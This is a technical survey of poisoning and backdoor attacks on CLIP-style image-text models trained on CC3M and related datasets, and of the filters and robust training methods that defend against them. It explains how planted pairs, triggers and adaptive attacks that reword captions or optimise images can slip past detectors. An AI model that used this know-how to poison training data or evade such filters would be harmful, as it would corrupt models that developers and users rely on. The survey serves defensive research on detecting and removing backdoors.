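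Both datasets were small fine-tuning sets for models already trained on hundreds of millions of pairs. The 116 altered examples made up 0.4 percent of their dataset, about 40 times the rate of the original backdoor in CC3M. The threat model gives the attacker access to the fine-tuning process, although the basic attack uses only altered data. The result shows that similarity scores can fail completely against a well-chosen target, but not that an outsider could achieve the same in a dataset like CC3M.

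A well-matched target also limits what the attacker gains. An attacker could profit by making a shop's search engine favour one tank top, but customers searching for a tank top would still find one. An attacker who wants a more harmful mistake, such as a safety filter that misreads an image, has to put something false in either the caption, where a comparison with the image may reveal it, or the pixels.

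## Filters that search the dataset for planted pairs

Sanitising a dataset means finding and removing its planted pairs before the final training run. The simplest filters check each pair on its own, while newer ones compare it with thousands of others.

### Duplicates and similarity thresholds

The most widely used filters were designed to improve quality, without an attacker in mind. The LAION and DataComp pipelines, as Gupta and Passerone describe them, delete duplicates and use a public CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its image. LAION's similarity threshold helped cut 12 to 15 billion downloaded pairs to 5.85 billion. A standard DataComp recipe keeps only the top-scoring 30 percent.

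Duplicate removal happens to work against the simplest targeted poisoning, in which an attacker pairs one photograph with many captions. If the attacker plants 35 such pairs, and the software detects the copies and keeps only one, 34 pairs are lost. Duplicate removal does not work against a backdoor that uses a different image in each pair.

A similarity threshold relies on planted captions fitting their images badly. When they do, it works better than expected, given CC3M's many accidental mismatches. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) planted pairs in a 100,000-pair subset of CC3M, then deleted the roughly 5 percent of the data with the lowest similarity. This removed 97 percent of the planted pairs in a patch backdoor and all of them in a targeted attack, but only 26 percent in BadCLIP++, which uses blended captions.

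The filter's result also depends on the CLIP model that computes the similarity. That model was trained on unchecked web data too, and if its training set contained the same planted pairs, it may give them high similarity scores. An attacker can also download the model and post only pairs that score above the threshold.

Gupta and Passerone's own detector relies on even stronger assumptions, because a defender must already have examples of an attack to detect it. They trained ordinary classifiers to recognise poisoned images from three known attacks, and would add another detector for each new attack.

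### Local outlier detection

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that CC3M can be cleaned. Their method needs no examples of the attack, no clean data and no public model.

The defender first trains a CLIP model on the suspect dataset, including any planted pairs. If the data contain a backdoor, the model learns it and embeds images with the trigger close together, far from clean images. The defender computes the embedding of every image and measures how isolated it is from a random batch of about 2,000 pairs.

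The basic measurement is $k\text{-dist}(q)$, the distance from an image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with $k$ set to 16. Neighbours can be images or captions. Some honest subjects are also thinly spread, so a large distance alone is weak evidence. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) therefore compares the image with its own neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

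Here $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$, and $o$ is each of those neighbours in turn. With $k = 16$, if the image's 16th nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.6 and each of its 16 neighbours has its own 16th neighbour at 0.3, the score is 2. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. DAO, a refinement of this score, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the embeddings occupy near that neighbour. SLOF is the special case where the power is always 1.

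At a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains 0.2 planted pairs on average. A planted image is therefore usually the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are clean pairs that are far away. Huang and colleagues use batches to save time, but batches probably also help detection. In the whole dataset, about 230 planted images lie close together, so the 16 nearest neighbours of each would all be other planted images, and it would appear to be in a crowded region.

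Scoring 2.3 million pairs takes 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. The training run before scoring takes about 100 GPU-hours, and the defender must then train the final model on the pairs that remain.

### How well it works on CC3M

Huang and colleagues mainly report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted pair scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect ranking gives 100 percent.

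The table shows their results for DAO with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The fourth column gives the share of clean pairs a defender would have to flag to catch 95 percent of the planted ones. For the last column, they deleted the highest-scoring 10 percent of the dataset and trained a new model on the rest.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | AUC | Honest pairs flagged | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
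| Patch | 0.01% | 99.86% | 0.28% | 100% | 0% |
| One chosen photograph | 0.01% | 99.96% | 0.06% | 100% | 0% |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 97.06% | 11.45% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.1% | 99.85% | 0.32% | 83.8% | 0.5% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 99.88% | 0.03% | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Faint periodic pattern | 0.1% | 99.69% | 0.05% | 67.3% | 0.2% |
| Photo filter that changes the colours | 0.1% | 99.62% | 0.27% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
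| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 99.67% | 0.20% | 79.5% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 98.76% | 4.30% | 74.7% | 15.0% |

Seven of the nine attacks fell below 1 percent. Deleting just 1 percent of the data was enough to stop the ordinary patch backdoor.

Detectors designed for labelled datasets did worse. One, which flags examples with unusually low training loss, had an AUC of 28 percent for the patch, much worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues point out that a pair's loss in contrastive training also depends on the other pairs in the batch, which makes it a noisy signal. The detection step of SafeCLIP, a method for training on poisoned data, reached an AUC of 83 percent.

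### Why a high AUC can leave planted pairs behind

An AUC is an average over all planted pairs, but an attack may need only the few that score lowest. Suppose 230 planted pairs are hidden among 2.3 million, and 227 of them score higher than every honest pair. The other three are outscored by 10.7 percent of the honest pairs. The AUC is still 99.86 percent, the same as for the patch, yet all three survive when the defender deletes the highest-scoring 10 percent of the dataset. Three pairs can be enough for a targeted attack, though they would be useless for a backdoor.

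A filter that performs well on average can still do poorly in the worst case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, measured an AUC of 99.6 percent for plain image-text similarity against a patch backdoor, but catching every planted pair would have required flagging 34 percent of the clean ones.

The AUC also doesn't show which attacks will survive filtering. In Huang and colleagues' results, the clean-label backdoor had the lowest AUC. Deleting 10 percent of the data must have left more than 80 of its roughly 1,600 planted pairs, but the attack failed completely, presumably because a clean-label backdoor needs many pairs. The colour-filter attack had a much higher AUC and probably kept a smaller share of its planted pairs, yet it still worked on nearly one image in ten. The only reliable test is to train a model on the filtered data and attack it, which a defender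 who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

### Limits of outlier detection

Detection was weaker when Huang and colleagues used the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to compute the embeddings. The AUC for clean-label poisoned pairs was only about 71 percent, and catching 95 percent of them would have required flagging about 79 percent of the unpoisoned pairs. The attack succeeded only 19 percent of the time on this encoder, so the model may have barely learned the trigger that was supposed to make the planted images detectable.

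Huang and colleagues suggest searching with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on the cleaned data. This is sensible, but it assumes that every trigger that works on the final model also affects the ResNet in a detectable way. An attacker might look for a trigger that works on the final model but that the ResNet search misses.

The method also assumes a low poisoning rate, which is safe for web data. SLOF's AUC for the patch stayed above 99.8 percent at poisoning rates up to 5 percent. It fell to 63 percent at a rate of 10 percent, when a batch contained about 200 planted images that could serve as each other's neighbours. Raising $k$ from 16 to 256 restored the AUC to 99.99 percent.

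On CC12M, DAO's AUC was 99.5 percent for the patch and 89.7 percent for clean-label pairs. On RedCaps, a collection of captioned images from Reddit, it was 93.8 percent for the patch. In a dataset of 12 million pairs, an AUC of 93.8 percent means that, on average, hundreds of thousands of honest pairs rank above a planted pair.

The compute required is another obstacle at web scale. If training time grows in proportion to the data, training on DataComp's 12.8 billion pairs would take more than 500,000 GPU-hours before the search could begin. A developer could save time by making fewer passes over the data, but the model may then learn less of the backdoor, making the planted images harder to find.

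Huang and colleagues tested one attacker who knew about the detector and controlled the training run. The attacker added a term to the loss that penalised high SLOF scores for planted images. This made the images easier to detect, raising the AUC to 100 percent. They suggest that making an image look ordinary in one batch does not make it look ordinary in all the others. A data-only attacker cannot change the loss, but could choose images, captions and triggers that are less likely to stand out. Huang and colleagues did not test that strategy.

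### Conformal detection

Chen and colleagues published CASCADE, a different kind of filter, in August 2026. It uses public models, so the defender doesn't have to train on the suspect data first. Unlike the other methods, it has a mathematical limit on the share of planted pairs it misses, though the limit holds only under certain conditions.

In the first stage, a public captioning model predicts what the embedding of a suitable caption would be, given the image. The filter then measures how similar the image is to this predicted caption and to the actual one. If $x$ is the image's embedding, $t$ that of the actual caption and $\hat t$ the prediction, the score is

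$$\Delta=\left|\cos(x,\hat t)-\cos(x,t)\right|$$

An accurate caption should fit the image about as well as the predicted one, so the difference between their similarity scores should be small. Using the difference also corrects for images that have low similarity to any text. The filter fits three bell curves to the differences across the whole dataset and accepts pairs that almost certainly belong to the curve with the smallest differences. It treats the 100 pairs with the largest differences as planted and leaves the rest undecided.

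In the second stage, the captions of those 100 pairs serve as a reference set. All captions in a backdoor attack are usually about the same target, so an undecided caption that resembles the reference captions is suspicious. Its nonconformity score $\alpha$ is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to them. Each reference caption gets a score $\alpha_i$ in the same way, from a comparison with the other 99. The filter then computes

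$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of reference captions with }\alpha_i\ge\alpha}{100+1}$$

and accepts the pair as honest if $p$ is no greater than a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, it accepts a caption only if at most four of the 100 reference captions are as unlike the rest as this one is.

The guarantee is that a planted pair reaching this stage gets through with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. If the new planted pair and the reference pairs all come from the same source, the new pair's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores. It therefore ranks in the top five with a probability of 5/101, or just under 5 percent.

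This reasoning requires the pairs to be exchangeable, meaning that the new pair could just as well have belonged to the reference set. Chen and colleagues call this an idealised condition. The filter picks the worst-matching pairs as its reference set, so they are not a random sample of planted pairs, and a few are not planted. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 92 to 98 percent of the 100 reference pairs were planted.

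They tested nine attacks, mostly at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent. To catch every planted pair, the filter had to flag 5.8 percent of the honest pairs on average, and at most 15.4 percent. The AUC was 99.99 percent for seven attacks and about 94 percent for the other two, a clean-label backdoor and BadCLIP (the predecessor of BadCLIP++). Filtering reduced the average attack success rate from 80 to 0.12 percent. ImageNet accuracy was 58.2 percent after filtering, compared with 59.7 percent after training on clean data. Training from scratch on CC3M gives far lower accuracy, so the models presumably started from a pretrained CLIP.

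Chen and colleagues also designed attacks against their own filter. They optimised the trigger so that marked images resembled the target in CLIP's embedding space, which weakens the first stage. To weaken the second, they paraphrased the planted captions or replaced them with independently written descriptions. The AUC fell only to 94–96 percent. Filtering reduced the share of images on which the attacks worked from 79–90 percent to 8–11 percent.

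These results may not apply to a small attack, mainly because the poisoning rates tested were high. A rate of 0.5 percent in the full CC3M is about 16,500 planted pairs, and the lowest rate tested, 0.3 percent, is about 10,000. If an attacker planted only 300, as in the original backdoor, CC3M's accidental mismatches would far outnumber them, and the 100 worst matches would probably be almost all accidental. The second stage would then search for captions that resemble a random collection of errors.

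Chen and colleagues tested contaminated reference sets and found that the AUC was still between 88 and 92 percent when 80 percent of the 50 reference pairs were clean. But an attacker who plants three pairs can supply at most three of the 100, however well the first stage works. The method therefore assumes a fairly high poisoning rate, while outlier detection works best at a low one.

### TraceGuard

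TraceGuard (Li et al., September 2026) argues that an attacker can disguise any single planted pair, but the pairs still have to act together to change the model, so a filter should look for signs of this joint effect.

The argument rests on how training examples reinforce each other. In one layer of a network, let $h_i$ be the input that example $i$ produces and $\delta_i$ the direction in which the example pushes the layer's output. If $g_i$ is the resulting change to the layer's parameters, then for two examples

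$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

where the angle brackets measure how far two quantities point the same way. Planted pairs with the same target push the output in similar directions. If their inputs are also similar, the changes add up instead of cancelling. A defender cannot observe the pushes without training the model, but can use a public CLIP model to look for unusual similarities among images and captions.

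TraceGuard computes six features for each pair.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Whether pairs with similar images have similar captions |
| Text-to-image support | Whether pairs with similar captions have similar images |
| Neighbour disagreement | Whether moving to similar images and then to similar captions leads to different pairs than the reverse order |
| Support gap | How much less similar the neighbours are in one medium than in the other |
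| Phrase frequency | How common the caption's most repeated phrase is in the dataset |
| Erasure gain | Whether deleting a phrase makes the caption more like those of similar images |

For example, a photograph of a cat with a caption about basketball has low image-to-text support because the ten most similar images mostly have captions about cats.

None of these features is enough on its own, since clean pairs about rare subjects can also have extreme values. TraceGuard therefore combines them into five rankings and looks for pairs near the top of several. It decides how many to remove by looking for a clear break between these pairs and the rest of the dataset. To refine this selection, it checks whether many of the suspicious captions share a phrase that is rare elsewhere. If they do, it can instead select all pairs containing that phrase. Otherwise, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature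 values. In an attack on a model that answers questions about images, this refinement raised the share of planted examples removed from 5 to 100 percent and cut the share of clean examples removed from 20 to 4 percent.

On average across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed 98.4 percent of planted examples and 5.4 percent of clean ones. Only five used CC3M, each with a subset of 100,000 pairs. The table compares TraceGuard with the similarity threshold on those five and on the backdoor triggered by everyday words, which used a different dataset. Both filters removed between 3.6 and 5.3 percent of the clean pairs.

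| Attack | Planted pairs removed by similarity threshold | Planted pairs removed by TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 100% |
| One chosen photograph | 100% | 100% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 91.3% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 100% |
| Everyday words as triggers | 9.1% | 100% |

The much simpler threshold does about as well as TraceGuard on the first four. TraceGuard does better on attacks whose captions fit their images. These include the everyday-word backdoor, whose similarity scores largely overlapped with those of clean pairs in an earlier test.

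ToxicTextCLIP shows that an attack can still succeed after a filter removes most of its planted pairs. TraceGuard removed 91 percent of the planted pairs, but the attack succeeded 94 percent of the time, slightly more often than without any filter. In a follow-up test, Li and colleagues removed only the planted pairs that TraceGuard had found and kept all the clean pairs. The attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent when they removed every planted pair.

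Li and colleagues also ran Huang and colleagues' detector. It found 4.8 percent of the patch-backdoor pairs while removing 5 percent of the clean ones, no better than deleting pairs at random. This is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 99.86 percent that Huang and colleagues measured, and suggests that the good results on CC3M may depend heavily on the set-up. One possible reason is that the detector only works if the model behind it has learned the trigger, which is less likely with 100,000 training pairs than with 2.3 million.

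TraceGuard's results also vary with the set-up. It found all the BadCLIP++ pairs in the main test, where they apparently made up about 0.3 percent of the data. In a separate test that varied the poisoning rate, it missed them at all four rates below 5 percent.

An attacker who knows about TraceGuard can sometimes evade it. Li and colleagues tried varying the wording of the planted captions and altering the images to agree better with their neighbours. Varying the wording did not affect the detection of BadCLIP++. Also altering the images cut the share of planted pairs found to 1 percent in some versions, but reduced the attack's success without any filter from 87 to about 8 percent. Their theory predicts this, because hiding the joint effect weakens it. The everyday-word backdoor did not fit the prediction. When its captions used just two alternative wordings, TraceGuard found only 13 percent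 of the planted pairs, and the attack was no weaker on average before filtering, although results varied widely between training runs.

The method also removed 5 to 10 percent of the data in clean datasets drawn from a single source and 20 percent in a clean dataset that mixed several sources, so a developer can't treat a deletion as evidence of an attack. Li and colleagues timed the feature computation on up to about 600,000 pairs, less than a fifth of CC3M, and found that the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of pairs.

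### Rewriting the captions

A developer can also throw away all the captions and have a captioning model write new ones from the images. A photograph of a cat with a planted caption about basketball then gets a caption about a cat. This removes swapped captions, however few there are, without the developer having to find them.

Developers of image generators already use machine-written captions to improve quality. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 popular generators in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. Since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, every generator in the survey with a published account of its captions has used machine-written ones.

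Rewriting captions works only when the false information is in the text. In a clean-label backdoor, a picture captioned as a banana does show one, so the new caption will probably mention a banana too, and the trigger remains in the image. Nightshade's altered pictures also keep their effect, because the captioning model still describes what a person would see.

Attackers can also target the captioning model. Wu and colleagues found that changes to an image's pixels too small for a person to notice can make the model describe something else entirely. The developer's own software then produces the mismatched pair, without the attacker writing any text. The attack worked more than 70 percent of the time on every captioning model they tested, including commercial services whose internals they could not see. Image generators trained on the resulting pairs drew the wrong subject for the affected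 prompts.

Simple image transformations before captioning disrupted most of these attacks, until Wu and colleagues designed versions of the attacks that survived the transformations. A stronger method that tries to clean the pixels worked, but it made the captions worse, and the captioning model was there to improve them. Rewriting the captions in a dataset like CC3M may also remove rare words such as "mangosteen" along with the attacker's text, because a captioning model can use only words it has learned.

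## Whether any filter could be complete

Comprehensive cleaning could mean removing every planted pair, removing enough of them that no attack works, or proving that a filter has done either. No filter that looks only at the dataset can be guaranteed to remove every planted pair while keeping the legitimate ones, because the same data could have arisen without an attack. Removing enough to stop an attack is more realistic, and Huang and colleagues did it on CC3M for most of the backdoors they tried. Proofs exist for small labelled datasets, but they show that planted examples have a limited effect and don't identify them.

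### How much is enough

A backdoor that uses 300 planted pairs is much easier to stop than an attack that aims 300 pairs at one photograph. Removing three-quarters of the pairs weakens the backdoor, but the targeted attack can still work with only three pairs left. A filter that catches each pair independently would need a catch rate of 99.7 percent to have a 95 percent chance of leaving fewer than three. Even then, the one or two pairs that remain might sometimes be enough for the targeted attack to work.

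An attacker who targets one photograph can also plant a hundred times as many pairs as the attack needs and still use no more than an ordinary backdoor requires.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that predicts a label, like any useful pattern in clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack cannot tell the two apart.

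In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Every label was still correct, and a cat in a hat is unusual but plausible. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model towards the answer "cat". The researchers also describe a trigger that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet model likely to answer "tennis ball".

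Every defence therefore needs an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing ones by the assumption they make.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Planted examples lie apart from clean ones in a model's embeddings | The attacker designs examples that blend in |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The trigger is something like a hat |
| Planted examples do not help the model classify clean ones | The planted examples have correct labels |
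| Every useful feature appears in many clean examples | The model needs to learn rare subjects |

The argument does not show that these assumptions are false for CC3M. Outlier detection relies on the first assumption, which held for most of the attacks that Huang and colleagues tested with a ResNet-50. A defender of CC3M can also use outside information, such as a public model trained on other data. If that model recognises a cat in a photograph captioned as basketball, the defender can spot the mismatch without any theory of triggers. The argument is strongest for clean-label backdoors, where the captions are true, and barely applies to a single photograph with false captions.

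Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If $g_\phi(k)$ is a model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ after training on $k$ other examples that have it, the strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

A feature's strength measures how much one more example changes the model. There is good reason to assume that no natural feature is stronger than the trigger. If one were, it would make a better backdoor, and the defender would have no reason to worry about the trigger first.

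They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, with eight attacks at poisoning rates of 1.5 to 10 percent. Before filtering, the models correctly classified between 11 and 76 percent of pictures with the trigger. After the highest-scoring 10 percent of the data was removed (20 percent in one case), they correctly classified 83 to 85 percent for all eight attacks. But estimating the strengths took 100,000 models for each attack, most of them trained on random halves of the data. At the training time that Huang and colleagues report for CC3M, the same procedure would take about 5 million GPU-hours. The poisoning rates were also at least 150 times that of the original CC3M backdoor.

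### The birthday cakes

In CC3M, 798 birthday-cake pictures have the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". This repetition is suspicious, but apparently nobody planted it, and the pictures probably come from a series of stock images. They make up about 0.03 percent of the dataset's pairs, three times the poisoning rate of the original backdoor.

To find out whether models had learned a backdoor from these pictures, Huang and colleagues searched for a trigger, starting with a cake picture that covered each image completely. They adjusted the cake picture and the area it covered to move the image's embedding towards that of the cake caption, with a penalty for covering too much. The resulting trigger worked on 92 percent of test images with their own CC3M model, and one they recovered from a public ResNet-50 model worked on 99 percent.

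One objection is that this kind of search can also find a pattern that steers a clean model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patches that do this in image classifiers trained on clean data. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which presents a backdoor detector for CLIP, notes that trigger searches can find adversarial noise instead of a planted trigger and raise false alarms.

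Huang and colleagues tried to answer the objection with their searches for a "great white shark" trigger, which did much worse. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the shark searches started from random values, while the cake search started from a picture of a cake. The final cake trigger may also still show a recognisable cake, in which case the model's answer is partly right, as it is for the tennis ball.

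The 99 percent result is harder to interpret because the public model was trained on CC12M, not CC3M. The repeated cakes could explain it only if CC12M contains them or something similar.

A better test would be to delete the 798 pairs, train a new model and repeat the search from the same cake picture. If the trigger still worked on 92 percent of images, the repetition could not be the cause. Without that test, the cakes are only a probable backdoor.

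### A fact about history

Whether an image-text pair was planted depends on its history, which the data may not reveal. Suppose the cakes did create a backdoor. The dataset would be the same whether they were uploaded innocently or by a vandal in 2017 who wanted that backdoor, and so would any model trained on it in the same way. A filter that examines only the dataset would treat the cakes the same in both cases, so if its task is to remove planted pairs and keep honest ones, it must be wrong in one of them.

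*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that learn to control a machine from recorded measurements. Any detector that accepts some clean dataset must also accept some poisoned one, even if the attacker is known to be able to alter only a few measurements. The proof does not cover image-text pairs, but the difficulty is the same because a poisoned record can match a genuine record of something else.

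Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that a successful trigger attack leaves statistical evidence, provided that the data source was clean at some earlier time. Their test builds a range of typical examples from each of two versions of the data. If the versions are independent clean samples and each range covers at least 95 percent of cases, a new example should fall in both ranges at least $0.95\times0.95$, or about 90 percent, of the time. A lower rate suggests tampering.

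This does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, who assume the defender has no clean version to compare with. Nobody has established that the original 2018 version of CC3M was clean. The proof also requires a finite set of labels, which rules out captions, and it does not cover attackers who add new examples. Hashes are a more direct record of what the data used to be, but only from the moment someone computed them.

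A developer can still remove harmful pairs whatever their origin. In the cake example, keeping one copy instead of 798 would probably be enough. Origin still matters to an investigator, because proof that someone planted one pair would make other pairs from the same website suspicious.

### Filtering and robust training

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that under certain conditions, anyone who can filter out planted pairs can also train a model that resists them, and vice versa. Using a resistant training method instead of filtering is therefore no easier under those conditions.

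They consider a classifier $h$ with two possible labels and a known set of patches that an attacker might add to an input. No patch changes the correct label. The robust loss on a dataset $S$ is

$$L(h,S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\max_{p}\mathbf{1}\{h(p(x))\neq y\}\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its label and $p$ one of the patches. The term in brackets is 1 if any patch makes the classifier's output differ from the label, and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore the share of examples on which at least one patch does this.

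If a filter removes enough planted examples and keeps nearly all the clean ones, minimising this loss on the remaining data gives a robust classifier. Conversely, the patches don't affect a robust classifier's predictions, so planted examples can be identified where those predictions disagree with the false labels. The first proof allows up to a third of the data to be planted, and the second allows up to a sixth. The theorem only requires a filter to remove enough planted examples for robust training to work, not all of them.

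Huang and colleagues cite the theorem in support of filtering, but several of its conditions fail for CC3M. It requires binary labels, which captions are not, and a known set of possible triggers, which a developer does not have. It also assumes that some classifier agrees with every clean label, which is impossible when many honest captions are wrong. Planted examples must have false labels, so the theorem does not cover clean-label backdoors. Even where the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the two problems are about equally hard, not that either has a practical solution.

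Manoj and Blum also examine when a backdoor is possible. They define memorisation capacity as the number of extra groups of inputs that a type of model can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. If this capacity is zero for the patches available to an attacker, no backdoor can succeed in their setting. If it is at least one, a backdoor exists, and the number of planted examples it needs does not depend on the amount of clean data. This gives some theoretical support to the evidence that the number of planted pairs matters more than their share of the dataset.

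A linear classifier has spare capacity when its inputs have $d$ dimensions but clean data vary in only $s$ of them. An attacker then has at least $d-s$ unused directions in which to hide a trigger. Reducing capacity might therefore prevent backdoors without any filter. Carlini and Terzis's smallest models never learned the backdoor, but models that small would also learn less from rare clean image-text pairs.

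A more recent theorem limits how well an attacker can hide the rule behind a backdoor. Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers attackers who convey the rule only through the labels of planted examples. If training can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. The attacker cannot protect the rule with a secret key, unlike the malicious trainer in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

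Kaneko confirmed the result on four language models. The result would help a developer who has already collected examples of the trigger, perhaps after an attack, but it does not help find the first examples, which is the main difficulty in CC3M.

### Attackers who know the filter

A filter defines a region of acceptable examples, and an attacker who knows the region can stay inside it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that examples inside the region can still do damage, at least to simple models.

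"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" tested five filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5 percent of each class. Two measured distance from the centre of the class, and the others measured training loss, distance from the nearest neighbours, and fit to the main directions in which the data vary. The attacker added planted examples equal to 3 percent of the original data. The classifier's error rose from 3 to 24 percent on a spam-detection dataset and from 12 to 29 percent on a film-review dataset. Older attacks that ignored the filters had failed against them, so stopping existing attacks is weak evidence that a filter will stop an informed attacker.

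The new attacks combined two methods. The attacker defeated filters that are sensitive to a few examples, such as those based on nearest neighbours, by placing planted examples close together so that each had near neighbours. Filters based on the centre of a class hardly change when someone adds a few examples, so the attacker searched for the most damaging examples within the distance these filters permit.

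Clustering the poisoned examples did not weaken the attacks. Koh and colleagues proved that for two common types of linear classifier, an attacker can achieve any possible effect with copies of just two distinct examples, one from each class, as long as the region of examples the filter accepts is fixed and has no dents or holes. Removing duplicates would not stop this, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

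These results come from a setting very different from CC3M. The models were linear, the datasets had at most 60,000 examples, and the attacker saw both the clean training data and the test data. The attacker aimed to raise the overall error rather than change one answer. A poisoning rate of 3 percent would be about 100,000 pairs in CC3M.

The clustering method also works poorly against Huang and colleagues' detector, because the detector's random batches break up the clusters. An attacker would need about 19,000 planted pairs in the researchers' copy of CC3M to give a planted image 16 planted neighbours in a typical batch.

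The search for damaging examples that stay within the filter's limits is more worrying. The everyday-word backdoor largely evaded TraceGuard when reworded, which suggests that Koh and colleagues' general point holds for image-text data. However, nobody has shown that an outsider can evade every filter with a few pairs in CC3M.

Defenders have an advantage when they filter a stored copy of a dataset. Someone who posted image-text pairs before 2018 could not have designed them to evade a filter published in 2025 or 2026, and cannot change the stored copies now. A developer who downloads the images again from the original links loses this advantage, because an attacker can read about current filters before buying a linked domain and replacing its images.

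### What a proof requires

The best-known proofs of resistance to poisoning do not depend on finding the planted examples. The developer splits the dataset into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. As *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) explains, the method works if each example is assigned to a part without regard to any other example that might be poisoned. Each planted example can then affect only one model.

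If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, changing one model's vote reduces the lead by at most two. An attacker with $r$ planted pairs therefore cannot change the answer if

$$n_1-n_2>2r$$

The largest such $r$ is a guaranteed lower limit on the certified radius, which *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) defines as the number of changes up to which a prediction stays the same. It applies to one prediction at a time.

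The table shows the smallest number of models that could give this guarantee for CC3M, assuming that they all agree.

| Planted pairs | Models needed | Image-text pairs for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | about 474,000 |
| 30 | 61 | about 54,000 |
| 300 | 601 | about 5,500 |

Resisting three poisoned pairs looks practical, but an attacker who expects this defence can plant 30. The models are also unlikely to agree completely, since even a model trained on all of CC3M classifies fewer than one in five ImageNet images correctly. If the data were split among 601 models, each would get, on average, fewer than one of the 456 captions that mention jellyfish. Khaddaj and colleagues object more generally that useful features often appear in only a few examples.

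*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) says that voting methods can require thousands of models and thousands of times more data than a single classifier. Recent work still uses small datasets. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) evaluates its guarantees on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

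For web data, a developer could assign pairs to models by domain instead of individually. All the planted pairs on one domain would then affect only one model, however many there were, so $r$ would count domains instead of pairs. If all seven models agreed, their prediction would withstand an attacker with three domains, but the guarantee would not cover an attacker who spread the same pairs over four.

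## Training on a dataset that may still be poisoned

A developer who cannot fully clean a dataset can train in a way that weakens the effect of planted pairs, as RoCLIP and SafeCLIP do, or train normally and repair the model afterwards, as CleanCLIP and GARD do. Each method stopped most of the attacks in its own paper, but a later attack defeated RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP. The two repair methods also need a set of trusted pairs, which may be hard to obtain. Training many models on separate parts of the data and having them vote comes with a guarantee, but each model would have too little data.

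### RoCLIP

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP. In every third pass over the data, RoCLIP pairs each image with the most similar caption in a pool instead of its own caption. The pool is about 2 percent the size of the dataset, and captions from each new batch replace the oldest ones.

In one of every three passes through the data, RoCLIP pairs each image with the closest caption in a pool instead of its own caption. This relies on the fact that models learn unpoisoned pairs sooner, because similar pairs reinforce each other. If a photograph of a deer has a planted caption about trucks, the closest caption in the pool is unlikely to be about trucks early in training. In the other two passes, the model trains on the original pairs, including the planted ones. RoCLIP also makes random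 changes to all images and captions, such as cropping a picture or replacing a word with a synonym.

In a test on a million CC3M pairs, targeted poisoning succeeded on 15 of 16 photographs without a defence and on two with RoCLIP. The success rate of a patch backdoor fell from 78 percent to zero. The random changes may account for much of the improvement. In a smaller test, they alone reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75 to 12.5 percent and of a backdoor from 42 to 0.3 percent. Training with RoCLIP took only about 6 percent longer.

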